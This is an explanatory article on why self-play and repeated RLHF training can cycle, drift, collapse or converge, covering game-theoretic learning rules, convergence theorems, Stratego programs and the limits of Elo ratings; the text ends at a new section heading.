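# Cycling and convergence in self-play and iterated training of AI systems

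## What are self-play, non-transitivity and convergence?

In self-play, an AI system learns by competing against copies of itself. This method has produced programs that outplay people at Go and chess, and researchers now use it on language models. But self-play can also cycle through the same strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose a program starts out always playing rock, and each new version trains until it beats the version before it. Version 2 always plays paper, which beats rock, version 3 always plays scissors, which beats paper, and version 4 always plays rock again, which beats scissors. Each new version wins every game against its predecessor, but version 4 is the same as version 1, so more rounds of training would not make the program any stronger.

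DeepMind (2019) used the same example when it described AlphaStar, its program for the video game StarCraft II. It attributed the problem to forgetting. An agent (a program that acts) may keep improving against its current version while losing the ability to beat an older one, and so end up "chasing its tail".

A few terms from game theory make the problem exact. A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action. "Always rock" is a policy, and so is "rock half the time, paper and scissors a quarter of the time each". A policy that randomises in this way is a mixed strategy. The payoff is the number a player receives when the game ends, here 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw:

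| Payoff to the player choosing the row | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |

This is a zero-sum game, meaning that the two players' payoffs always add up to zero. A best response is the policy with the highest average payoff against a given opponent. Against "always rock", the best response is "always paper", with a payoff of 1. Against the policy that plays rock half the time, it is still "always paper", which wins half the games and loses a quarter, for an average payoff of 0.25.

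A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, from which no player can gain by changing only its own policy. Rock-paper-scissors has exactly one, in which both players choose each action a third of the time. A policy's exploitability measures how far it falls short of equilibrium, and is the most an opponent can win against it on average. If a policy plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s, an opponent earns r − s by playing paper, s − p by playing rock and p − r by playing scissors. Exploitability is the largest of these three numbers. They sum to zero, so the largest is zero only when all three are, which means r = p = s. "Always rock" has an exploitability of 1, the worst possible, and so does every other version in the loop above.

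*Unbeatable Imitation* (2010) treats rock-paper-scissors as the standard example of a game in which an opponent can exploit, without limit, a player who copies whatever has just succeeded. If the imitator plays rock, the opponent plays paper. The imitator then switches to paper, and the opponent plays scissors. The imitator goes through the same cycle as the self-play program and, because its moves are predictable, loses a point every round.

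### The self-play loop and its hidden assumption

Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, wrote self-play out as a short algorithm. In words:

1. Start with any agent v₁.
2. At step t, freeze a copy of the current agent vₜ and train against that copy until a new agent vₜ₊₁ beats it.
3. Make vₜ₊₁ the current agent, go back to step 2, and after T rounds return the last agent.

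The loop checks only that vₜ₊₁ beats vₜ. Anyone who expects it to produce a strong player is also assuming that an agent that beats the previous version beats all the earlier ones.

In some games the assumption holds. A game is transitive if, whenever A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. Balduzzi and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which every agent has a single rating and the result of a match depends only on the difference between the two ratings. A version that beats the last one then has a higher rating, so the rating rises with every such step. In these games, self-play also has an advantage over training against one fixed opponent, because a copy of the agent is always as strong as the agent itself. In the Elo system, which is used to rate chess players, the probability of winning follows an S-shaped curve that flattens out when the gap in ratings is large. An agent rated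 far above a fixed opponent therefore wins nearly every game, and small improvements barely change its results, which leaves it little to learn from.

In a non-transitive game, there are policies A, B and C such that A beats B and B beats C, but A does not beat C. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024) write in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* that the plain self-play loop is effective in transitive games but can fall into cycles in non-transitive ones. Rock-paper-scissors is an extreme case, because every policy's wins against some opponents are exactly offset by losses against others, so "getting better" in general has no meaning. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that, under mild technical conditions, every symmetric two-player zero-sum game splits into a transitive part and a cyclic part, and they add that few games are purely one or the other. A program may therefore improve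 in general while also cycling.

### Training on human preferences

Chatbots learn much of their manner from people's judgements, by a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out what became the standard recipe, which OpenAI used for its InstructGPT models. They first trained GPT-3 to imitate answers written by people. Then they showed hired labellers between four and nine responses to the same prompt and had them rank these, which yields pairs of a preferred and a rejected response. On those pairs they trained a reward model, a second network that gives each response one score, in such a way that the gap between two scores predicts how likely a labeller is to prefer one response over the other. (This is the Bradley-Terry model of preferences. It has the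 same form as Elo, and like Elo it is transitive by construction.) Last, they adjusted the language model, which is the policy here, to produce responses with high scores. For a response y to a prompt x, the quantity to maximise was

r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ),

where r is the score, π the policy in training and π_ref the reference policy, meaning the model as it stood before this stage. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the second term is the KL penalty, a cost that grows as the new policy's probabilities move away from the reference policy's. It is there because the reward model only approximates what people want, and a policy that strays far enough will find responses that score well without being good. A larger β keeps the policy closer to home.

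RLHF starts to resemble self-play when developers repeat the procedure. With one fixed reward model, the policy is trained towards one fixed target, so a rock-paper-scissors cycle can't arise. Ouyang and colleagues noted that the steps after imitation could be repeated, with new comparisons made on the best current policy, although most of their own comparisons came from the earlier, imitation-trained models. Others soon adopted this approach. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes Anthropic's early assistant and Meta's Llama 2 as going through RLHF roughly weekly, with each new model supplying the responses for people to compare. By 2026, according to Lambert's continually updated textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), leading models such as ChatGPT and Claude go through many such rounds.

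Repeated RLHF resembles self-play in that it rewards a response for being preferred to the model's other recent responses, with a human judge in place of the rules of a game. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) describes a version even closer to self-play, in which two current policies answer the same prompts each round, a judge picks the better answer, and both policies can then be updated. The transitivity of a reward model gives limited protection against cycling, because each round can bring a new reward model fitted to new comparisons, and its scores need not agree with those of earlier rounds. (Whether the judges' own preferences are cyclic is a separate question.) The KL penalty also gives limited protection if each round uses the previous round's model as its reference, because the penalty then limits the size of each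 step but not the total distance from the original model.

Repeated rounds can still help. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) compared two training runs with the same settings and equally large sets of preference data. One set came only from early models, while the other also included comparisons from later rounds. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the model trained on the mixture. This is good evidence that a few rounds help, but it doesn't show where a long series of them would lead.

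### Five ways it can go

Training over many rounds, whether in a game or on preferences, can settle at a point, cycle, drift in one direction, collapse to one behaviour, or become an arms race in which both sides keep improving. These outcomes are easy to confuse, partly because several look identical when only consecutive rounds are compared.

Training converges, in the ordinary sense, when successive versions differ less and less until more training changes nothing. This does not guarantee that the final version is good. Zhang and colleagues warn that plain self-play can also get stuck in a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve but a large one would.

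When self-play cycles, the versions keep changing and old behaviour comes back. You can detect this by playing the newest version against every earlier one. Doing this for each new version gives a table called a cross-play matrix. In the rock-paper-scissors loop, version 4 beats version 3, loses to version 2 and draws with version 1, so someone who tested it only against version 3 would mistake the cycle for steady progress.

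Drift is change that continues in one direction and does not return. A chatbot whose answers got a little longer every round would be drifting. This example is realistic, since Lambert lists a bias towards length among the known problems of RLHF. Over a short stretch of training, nobody can tell drift from a slow cycle, because less than half a turn of a large circle also looks like movement in one direction.

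Collapse is the loss of variety within a single policy. It is usually measured by entropy, which is highest when a policy spreads its probability evenly and zero when it always does the same thing. Anthropic's researchers found that RLHF tends to lower entropy, and they worried about the effect on later rounds, since people would have less varied responses to compare. As a partial remedy, they gave crowdworkers several saved versions of the model at once. A process can collapse and cycle at the same time. In the rock-paper-scissors program, each version has zero entropy, but the sequence of versions still cycles.

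Another possible outcome is an arms race, which is what people hope for when they use self-play. Each version beats all those before it and so gives its successor a harder opponent. This requires a game in which players have room to get stronger, as they do in chess but not in rock-paper-scissors. *GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists this as one of the attractions of training language models on two-player games, because the same model plays both sides and its opponent improves along with it.

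The score can't show whether self-play has produced an arms race because, as Li and colleagues point out, the payoff averaged over both sides of a zero-sum game is always zero, however well or badly the two copies play. They therefore looked for progress outside the self-play loop, using 13 tests of reasoning that were mostly far removed from the games. A small open model, Qwen3-4B-Base, averaged 45.5 per cent on these tests before training, 62.5 after imitating the recorded games of a larger model that had played against itself, and 64.9 after a further stage of its own self-play. Most of the gain came from imitation, but the 2.4 points from the model's own self-play suggest that it learned something useful beyond the games. They don't show whether the final version would beat every earlier one at the games themselves.

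### The last version and the average of all versions

Whether a process "converges" depends on what one measures. The last iterate is the policy at the end of training. The average iterate is the mixture of all the policies that training passed through, which one can play by picking a saved version at random before each game. In the rock-paper-scissors loop, the last iterate keeps cycling and always has an exploitability of 1, while the average iterate approaches an even mix of the three moves. After three rounds the average is exactly even, and its exploitability is zero. After four rounds it leans towards rock and its exploitability is 0.25, but after a hundred rounds its exploitability is only 0.01.

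This pattern extends beyond rock-paper-scissors. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) restates a classical theorem that if both players in a two-player zero-sum game use no-regret learning rules, the average of their policies approaches a Nash equilibrium. (A rule is no-regret if, in the long run, it does on average at least as well as the best single action would have done.) The program that always trains to beat its last copy doesn't meet that condition in general, and its average approaches equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors because the game is symmetric. The theorem doesn't guarantee convergence in the last iterate. Last-iterate convergence means that the current policies themselves approach equilibrium, so the most any player could gain by switching policies shrinks towards zero as training goes on.

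For a language model, the last iterate is usually the one that matters. Playing the average would mean keeping every past version and drawing one of them for each prompt, and *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (2024) describes the storage and computation this requires as prohibitive. Averaging the networks' weights doesn't solve the problem, because the resulting network is not in general equivalent to a mixture of the original policies. Lambert writes that the model at the end of reinforcement learning is often the one that users get. If the training was cycling, that model's behavior depends on when training stopped. The rock-paper-scissors loop, for example, yields a scissors player after 99 rounds and a rock player after 100.

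## Why do simple learning rules circle an equilibrium, and what makes them settle?

The rock-paper-scissors program jumps from one pure move to the next, but learning rules that make smaller, more careful updates can also cycle, even in a very simple game. One player chooses a number x and tries to make the product xy small, while the other chooses a number y and tries to make it large. The only equilibrium is x = y = 0, where neither player can change the product by moving alone.

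Let both players take gradient steps, meaning that each shifts its number a little in the direction that improves its own result, treating the other's current number as fixed. If they move at the same time with steps of size h, the rule is

x_new = x − h·y
y_new = y + h·x.

From x = 1 and y = 0, the second player raises y. Once y is positive the first player lowers x, and once x is negative the second player lowers y again. The pair (x, y) travels around the equilibrium, and it also moves outward. Squaring the two lines and adding them gives

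x_new² + y_new² = (1 + h²)(x² + y²),

so each step multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by 1 + h². At h = 0.1 a lap takes about 63 steps, and the distance grows about 1.64-fold in 100 steps. A smaller h slows the spiral but can't reverse it, because 1 + h² is above 1 for every step size. The joint step always points at right angles to the line back to the equilibrium, and a straight step along the edge of a circle ends outside the circle.

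*Revisiting Stochastic Extragradient* (2019) notes that simultaneous gradient steps diverge in this way on bilinear problems, where the payoff is linear in each player's choice. These include every two-player zero-sum game with a payoff table, since the average payoff is linear in each player's probabilities. The only difference from the example is that probabilities must stay between 0 and 1.

One extra calculation per step turns the spiral inward. In the extragradient method, both players first compute a trial step, x′ = x − h·y and y′ = y + h·x. They then go back to where they were and move using the gradient at the trial point:

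x_new = x − h·y′ = (1 − h²)x − h·y
y_new = y + h·x′ = (1 − h²)y + h·x.

The new factor 1 − h² pulls both numbers towards zero. Each step now multiplies the squared distance by 1 − h² + h⁴, so at h = 0.1 the distance shrinks to about 0.61 of its starting value in 100 steps. The method converges here for any h below 1 and is fastest at about 0.71, where each step removes a quarter of the squared distance.

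### Multiplicative weights and the distance that never changes

For games with a list of actions, the textbook learning rule is multiplicative weights. Each round, a player multiplies the probability of every action by a factor that grows with the action's payoff, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one:

x_new(a) = x(a)·exp(η·v(a)) / Z, where Z = Σ x(b)·exp(η·v(b)).

Here v(a) is the average payoff of action a against the opponent's current policy, η is the learning rate, and the sum runs over all actions b. If two copies both play rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, rock earns 0 on average, paper 0.25 and scissors −0.25. With η = 0.4, the probability of paper rises from 0.25 to 0.276, that of scissors falls to 0.226, and that of rock hardly changes. If η shrinks at a suitable rate, the rule is no-regret, so the two players' time-averaged policies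 approach equilibrium.

The policies themselves don't settle. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning*, studied a family of such rules called "follow the regularised leader". A player using one of these rules chooses the policy that maximises its total payoff so far, minus a penalty for favouring some actions too heavily over others. Different penalties give different rules, including multiplicative weights and a form of gradient descent. The paper treats learning in continuous time, which is the limit of infinitely small steps. It proves that learning is Poincaré recurrent in any two-player zero-sum game with an interior equilibrium (one that gives every action some probability). This means that from almost every starting point, the players return arbitrarily close to where they began, infinitely often.

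The proof rests on a quantity that learning can't change. For multiplicative weights it is, up to a constant, the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the equilibrium policy x* to the current policy x, added up over the two players:

Σ x*(a)·log( x*(a) / x(a) ).

An equilibrium policy with full support makes the opponent indifferent between all its actions, so whatever one player would gain by switching to its equilibrium policy, the other would lose by doing the same. These effects cancel, and the total distance stays fixed. In rock-paper-scissors with two identical copies, the product r·p·s of the three probabilities never changes, because their growth rates (s − p, r − s and p − r) add up to zero. The product is 1/32 for the policy in the example and 1/27 at equilibrium, so continuous learning can never take that policy to equilibrium.

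A fixed distance doesn't by itself bring the players back to their starting point. Mertikopoulos and colleagues also showed that learning preserves volume in the space of accumulated payoff differences, so a small cloud of starting points may stretch and fold but can't shrink to a point. A theorem of Poincaré then implies that the players must keep revisiting the places they have been, because their learning preserves volume and stays within bounds.

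If no equilibrium uses every action, learning drops the actions that no equilibrium uses and keeps circling among the others. It converges to a single policy for each player only if the game has only one equilibrium and it is pure.

### Why finite steps spiral outward and the average still settles

Computers take finite steps, which push multiplicative weights away from an interior equilibrium, just as they did in the xy game. In rock-paper-scissors, each update divides the product r·p·s by Z³. Since exp(u) is at least 1 + u, Z is at least 1 plus η times the average payoff. That payoff is zero between identical copies, so the product falls at every step unless the policy is already at equilibrium. In the example, Z is 1.0025 and the product drops from 0.03125 to 0.0310. Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, proved more generally that the divergence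 from an interior equilibrium never decreases, even when the players use different learning rates or rates that shrink over time, and that play moves towards the boundary, where some probabilities approach zero.

The players' average policies can converge to the equilibrium even while their current policies move away from it. Bailey and Piliouras (2019), in *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games*, showed how this happens for gradient descent with a fixed step in games with two actions per player and one fully mixed equilibrium. After a finite number of rounds, at least one player is always playing a pure action. The players' accumulated payoffs rotate around the equilibrium, and each lap is enough longer than the last that T rounds contain only about √T laps. Each lap adds a bounded amount of regret (the shortfall against the best single action in hindsight), so total regret grows like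 √T. Regret per round therefore shrinks like 1/√T, which makes the average policies converge.

Low regret for both players forces their average policies towards equilibrium. Suppose player 1's average payoff was u and each player's regret per round is at most ε. Then no single action would have earned player 1 more than u + ε against player 2's average policy, and no single action by player 2 would have held player 1's average policy below u − ε. The gains each player could make by deviating alone from these average policies therefore sum to at most 2ε.

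This argument holds only if the players' choices are bounded. In the xy game, where they are unbounded, the average of x over T steps is exactly (last y − first y)/(h·T). When the players update simultaneously, they spiral outward exponentially, so the average also diverges. If they take turns instead, with the second responding to the first's new number, the quantity x² − h·xy + y² stays constant. For any h below 2, the pair then circles for ever at a bounded distance, and the average approaches zero at the rate 1/T. *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (2025) derives a bound of the same order for average play in games with mixed strategies.

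The averaging theorem also requires the game to stay the same. In *Online Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games* (2021), Fiez, Sim and colleagues varied the payoffs periodically but kept the equilibrium fixed. Play was still recurrent, but they found very simple games of this kind in which the average policy doesn't converge to the equilibrium.

### Averaging and fictitious play

The oldest remedy puts the average inside the learning rule. In fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, each player chooses a best response to the average of everything its opponent has played so far:

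next move = best response to (1/t)·(sum of the opponent's first t moves).

Julia Robinson proved in the same year that in zero-sum games with finitely many actions, the averages converge to equilibrium.

In rock-paper-scissors, if two copies start with rock and keep their last move whenever it ties for best, they play rock once, paper 3 times, scissors 6 times, rock 9 times and paper 12 times. Each move is still pure and fully exploitable, but the exploitability of their average play falls from 0.3 after 10 rounds to 0.21 after 19 and 0.16 after 31.

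The useful output of fictitious play is the mixture of its old policies rather than its current policy. This is a weakness when the policies are neural networks, as Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025) also point out in *The Harder Path*. At scale, fictitious play therefore has to store old policies or train a second network to imitate their mixture.

### Optimism and look-ahead

Extragradient makes the current policy itself converge, at the price of two gradient calculations per step. Optimistic gradient descent gets a similar effect from one, by using the change in the last gradient to predict the next. In the xy game the rule is

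x_new = x − 2h·y + h·y_old
y_new = y + 2h·x − h·x_old,

where "old" marks the values one step earlier. If y has been rising, the first player acts as though it will rise further. The same change turns multiplicative weights into its optimistic version, with 2v(a) − v_old(a) in place of v(a).

On unconstrained bilinear games, extragradient and optimistic descent both converge at a linear rate, meaning that the distance to equilibrium shrinks by at least a fixed percentage per step. *Convergence of Gradient Methods on Bilinear Zero-Sum Games* (2019) credits the proof for extragradient to Korpelevich in 1976 and the proof for optimistic descent to Liang and Stokes in 2019. The percentage depends on the game. *A Tight and Unified Analysis of Gradient-Based Methods for a Whole Spectrum* (2019) guarantees extragradient a gain per step that shrinks with the square of the ratio of the payoff matrix's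 smallest non-zero singular value to its largest (roughly, how weakly and how strongly the players' choices can affect each other). If the ratio is 1 to 100, progress can be very slow.

Daskalakis and Panageas (2018) proved in *Last-Iterate Convergence* that optimistic multiplicative weights also converges in the last iterate for mixed strategies, where probabilities must stay positive and add up to one. However, Fiegel and colleagues cite a 2024 proof that optimistic methods in this family can't guarantee a last-iterate rate of 1/T unless the bound includes a constant that depends on the game.

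### A penalty with a moving reference

Another way to stop the cycling is to change the game. Perolat, Munos and colleagues (2020), in *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games*, replaced each player's reward r by

r − β·log( π(a)/μ(a) ) + β·log( π_opp(b)/μ_opp(b) ),

where a and b are the two players' actions, π and π_opp their current policies, and μ and μ_opp fixed reference policies. The first logarithm is the KL penalty of RLHF. The second gives the opponent's penalty back as a bonus, which keeps the game zero-sum.

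Without the penalty, the distance to an interior equilibrium stays constant in continuous time. Adding the penalty makes play converge, because the distance to the altered game's equilibrium falls at a rate of at least β times the remaining KL divergence. But the penalty also shifts that equilibrium away from the original one.

Perolat and colleagues removed this error in stages. At each stage they solved the altered game and made its solution the reference for the next. Each stage reduces the KL divergence from the original game's equilibrium to the current policy by at least the KL divergence between the new policy and the previous one, and the policies converge to that equilibrium. The theorem covers two-player zero-sum games with hidden information and some games with more players. It assumes continuous time, an exact solution at every stage, and a reference that gives every action positive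 probability.

A later paper, on the program DeepNash, includes an example using matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other if they differ. At equilibrium, both players choose heads half the time. With a penalty weight of 0.2 and a reference that plays heads 99.9 per cent of the time, the players end the first stage choosing heads with probabilities 0.896 and 0.263. Repeating the calculation from those probabilities gives 0.47 and 0.39, and then 0.48 and 0.50.

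DeepNash was the first large test of the method. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, trained it at DeepMind to play Stratego, a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. The game has about 10^535 possible states, against 10^360 for Go, and bluffing matters, so a good player has to randomise. DeepNash learned by self-play alone, in the same cycle as above:

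1. Add the penalty relative to the reference policy to the reward.
2. Train a neural network for a fixed number of steps, until it is roughly at the altered game's equilibrium.
3. Make the resulting policy the new reference, blending gradually from the old reward to the new one, and repeat.

They also trimmed very unlikely actions from the policy, because the network never gave a bad move a probability of exactly zero. In April 2022 DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games against strong human players on the Gravon platform and reached third place in its rankings. It also won over 97 per cent of its games against earlier Stratego programs. These results are evidence of strong play, but they don't show how close the policy was to equilibrium, because measuring exploitability requires computing a best response, which nobody can do for a game of this size. The convergence proof doesn't establish this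 either, because it covers exact updates and not a network trained for a fixed number of steps.

Its successor, Ataraxos, described in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025), beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. Training cost a few thousand dollars. Ataraxos keeps the penalty but starts training with a strong one and large updates, then reduces both together. In the xy game, weakening the penalty while keeping the large steps would bring back the outward spiral. If each player also pays a penalty of (β/2) times the square of its own number, plain gradient steps converge only when h is below 2β/(1 + β²). With β = 0.1 that allows steps of up to about 0.2, and with β = 0.01 only about 0.02.

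### Beyond zero-sum games

All these guarantees depend on the game being zero-sum or close to it. In 1964 Lloyd Shapley found a game with three actions per player in which fictitious play never settles. One version of it is rock-paper-scissors with new payoffs: the winner gets 2, the loser gets 1, and a draw leaves both with nothing. Each cell shows the row player's payoff and then the column player's:

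| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0, 0 | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |
| Paper | 2, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| Scissors | 1, 2 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose the row player in Shapley's game starts with rock and the column player with scissors. The column player switches to paper, the row player to scissors, the column player to rock, the row player to paper, the column player back to scissors and the row player back to rock. In this game, even the average fails to converge. In zero-sum rock-paper-scissors, each run of repeated moves was three rounds longer than the one before, so each run was a smaller share of the history. In Shapley's game, each run is more than twice as long as the one before, so by the time it ends it makes up more than half of the history and the average keeps shifting. The example rules out fictitious play as a method for all games, but it doesn't rule out other learning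 rules.

In 2003, Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved that no smooth, deterministic, uncoupled learning rule that works only from the players' current policies reaches a Nash equilibrium in every game. A rule is uncoupled if a player's updates don't depend on the other players' payoffs, which is true of every rule described so far. The result doesn't rule out convergence in zero-sum games, where a player's own payoffs determine the opponent's. It also doesn't cover rules with random moves. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) reports that a 2006 paper by Hart and Mas-Colell contains an uncoupled rule of this kind that converges to approximate equilibria.

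Milionis and colleagues dropped the requirement that the rule be uncoupled, so players may know everything about each other's payoffs. They proved that some games still have no continuous, deterministic and memoryless rule that converges to the set of Nash equilibria from every starting point. Their example is a variant of rock-paper-scissors whose equilibria form a closed loop. The space of all policies has no hole, so a loop can't attract every point in it, much as you can't shrink a solid disc onto its rim without tearing it.

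Their definition of convergence is strict, though, because it excludes rules that reach an equilibrium from every start but could still go around a circuit if nudged slightly along the way. The theorem also doesn't cover rules that use randomness or remember past play, so it doesn't apply directly to most real training. And its game is degenerate, meaning it depends on exact coincidences between payoffs. For every non-degenerate game, they showed that a rule can converge by picking one equilibrium and moving straight towards it. Aiming for approximate equilibria doesn't avoid the problem entirely. With payoffs between 0 and 1 and a tolerance of up to about 0.09, they found a set of games, this time not a negligible one, in which no rule of the kind the theorem covers has exactly the approximate equilibria as its resting places.

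Moving straight to an equilibrium is hardly learning, since a rule must find the equilibrium first, and computer scientists know of no fast way to do that in general. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) argue in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* that this computational difficulty is the real obstacle. They conjecture that if some rule converges in every game and each of its steps is quick to compute, then P = PPAD, which would mean that a fast algorithm for finding Nash equilibria exists. They proved this for the rule that moves straight to an equilibrium and derived a similarly unlikely consequence for a second family of convergent rules, but the general conjecture remains open.

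### Noisy gradients and neural networks

The convergence results for optimism and look-ahead assume exact gradients. In practice, a program estimates its gradient from a sample of games, and the noise can cancel the benefit of looking ahead. *Optimal Extragradient-Based Bilinearly-Coupled Saddle-Point Optimization* (2022) shows that, with step size h, noise of variance σ² can add up to 2h²σ² to the expected squared distance from equilibrium at each extragradient step. In the xy game, each step also reduces the squared distance by only about h² times its current value. The two effects balance at a squared distance on the order of σ². Both scale with h², so reducing h doesn't lower that distance.

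Making the trial step longer than the real one helps. With a trial step of 0.5 and a real step of 0.01, the same calculation gives a balance at about 0.013σ², and shrinking the real step further brings the balance closer to zero. *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026) lists noisy gradients among the settings where look-ahead and optimistic methods have worked, so noise doesn't make last-iterate convergence impossible.

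Learning is harder still under bandit feedback, where a player sees only the noisy payoff of the action it took. Fiegel and colleagues proved that if the players also can't see each other's actions, last-iterate convergence is slower than convergence of the average. As one player nears its equilibrium policy, the other player's actions all earn nearly the same, so that player has little to learn from. Hait, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games*, showed that seeing the opponent's action is enough to remove this slowdown. They point out that learning from preferences meets this condition, because the algorithm chooses both options to compare. The table gives the best rates at which the gap to equilibrium can shrink over T rounds, leaving out logarithmic factors and the size of the game.

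| What each player observes | Average of all policies | Current policy |
|---|---|---|
| Exact gradient | 1/T | 1/T |
| Noisy payoff and the opponent's action | 1/T^(1/2) | 1/T^(1/2) |
| Noisy payoff only | 1/T^(1/2) | 1/T^(1/3) on average, 1/T^(1/4) with high probability |

If the constants were all 1, reaching a gap of 0.01 would take 10,000 rounds at the rate 1/T^(1/2) and 100 million at the rate 1/T^(1/4).

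These theorems are about tables of probabilities. A neural network shares its parameters across millions of situations, so an update that improves play in one position changes play in others, and the proofs above don't cover that effect. Only the practical advice carries over to networks, and the evidence for it is how well the programs play.

Some of that evidence suggests that a simple penalty helps a lot. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a network to play a fast strategy game with hidden information, using only games against its current self. Their safeguards were limits on the size of each update and an entropy bonus, which has the same effect as a KL penalty towards uniformly random play. The program ranked first in all ten weekly standings during two months on the public ladder, and won 189 games and lost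 67 against the player the community regards as the best ever.

Straka and colleagues also tested a substitute for averaging policies that takes little compute: a running average of the network's parameters over roughly the last thousand training iterations. Averaged parameters aren't a mixture of the old policies, so the theorems on average play don't apply. Yet from the 4,000th iteration on, the averaged network beat the latest one at every checkpoint in all three large runs. Its lead averaged 65 Elo points, equivalent to winning about 59 per cent of games, but had shrunk to 32 points by iteration 39,000. Straka and colleagues suggest that averaging smooths out abrupt changes and preserves answers to opponents that the latest version no longer meets, but they leave open when and why it helps.

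## How much non-transitivity do real games contain?

Whether self-play cycles depends on the game as well as on the learning rule. The split into a transitive and a cyclic part that Balduzzi and colleagues proved gives a way to measure how cyclic a game is. Let φ(v, w) be the average margin by which agent v beats agent w, which is negative if v loses. Then

φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w) + c(v, w).

The rating f(v) is v's average margin against the whole population of agents, and c(v, w) is the part of v's margin against w that the difference in their ratings doesn't explain. Every win for one agent is a loss for another, so the ratings average zero over the population. Averaging c(v, w) over all opponents w then gives f(v) − f(v) + 0 = 0, so an agent's cyclic gains and losses cancel out, as they do in rock-paper-scissors. Summed over all pairs of agents, the squared margins equal the squared rating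 differences plus the squared cyclic parts, so you can calculate what share of a game is cyclic. For neural networks, which have infinitely many possible settings, the averages become integrals, and you first have to decide how much weight each agent gets.

To show what a purely cyclic game looks like, Balduzzi and colleagues use the disc game. Each agent is a point (v₁, v₂) in a disc, and the margin is

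φ(v, w) = v₁w₂ − v₂w₁.

This equals the product of the two points' distances from the centre and the sine of the angle from v to w. An agent therefore beats every opponent less than half a turn anticlockwise from it and loses to every opponent less than half a turn clockwise from it. If you space rock, scissors and paper evenly around the rim, in that order anticlockwise, you get rock-paper-scissors. Each agent's margins average zero over the whole disc, so all agents have the same rating.

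In this game, an agent that takes small gradient steps against its own copy moves in the direction (v₂, −v₁), which is clockwise and perpendicular to the line from the centre, much as in the xy game. Each new version beats the one before it, but once the agent has gone more than halfway round, it loses to the version it started from. The steps also move it outward to the rim, where margins are larger, so its games become more one-sided while its average result stays at zero.

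### What a rising rating can hide

Suppose a training run saves three checkpoints, A, B and C, in that order, and they play each other many times. B beats A by 0.3, which means it wins 65 per cent of the games and loses 35. C beats B by the same margin, but A beats C by 0.1, or 55 per cent to 45. The cross-play matrix is then:

| Margin of the row player | A | B | C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
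| A | 0 | −0.3 | 0.1 | −0.067 |
| B | 0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | 0 |
| C | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.067 |

The averages are the ratings, and they rise steadily from A to C. Subtracting what they predict for each match leaves the cyclic part:

| Match | Margin | Difference in ratings | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| B against A | 0.3 | 0.067 | 0.233 |
| C against B | 0.3 | 0.067 | 0.233 |
| A against C | 0.1 | −0.133 | 0.233 |

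The cyclic part accounts for 0.163 of the 0.19 total of squared margins, or about 86 per cent. Someone who looked only at the ratings would see a program that improved at every checkpoint and would miss the rock-paper-scissors pattern in the results.

Ratings based on only some of the matches can mislead even more. A 65 per cent win rate corresponds to a lead of about 108 Elo points. If the developers compare each checkpoint only with the one before it, C ends up 215 points above A, even though A beats C. If they match A and B only against C, A ends up 35 points above C and 142 above B. In *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity*, Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024) proved that whenever the true winning chances don't fit Elo's formula, at least two ways of choosing who plays whom lead to different final ratings.

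Even with a complete table, the ratings depend on which agents are included. Adding a second copy of A changes the ratings to −0.05 for each A, 0.075 for B and 0.025 for C, so B overtakes C although no result has changed. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) describes how near-copies of an agent can distort Elo ratings in the same way.

A large leftover doesn't prove that there is a cycle. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) describes three players, of whom the first narrowly beats both others and the second beats the third heavily. This game is transitive in the ordinary sense, since the first player beats everyone. But if the narrow wins are 55 per cent and the heavy one is 95, the second player has a higher average margin than the first (0.267 against 0.067), and the leftover is 0.3 on every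 pair, which is more than in the checkpoint example. You therefore also have to check whether the wins themselves form a cycle, as they do for A, B and C. That takes many games, because you have to be confident of the result of even the closest match. A's 55 per cent against C would need about 400 games to lie two standard errors from an even result.

### The spinning top

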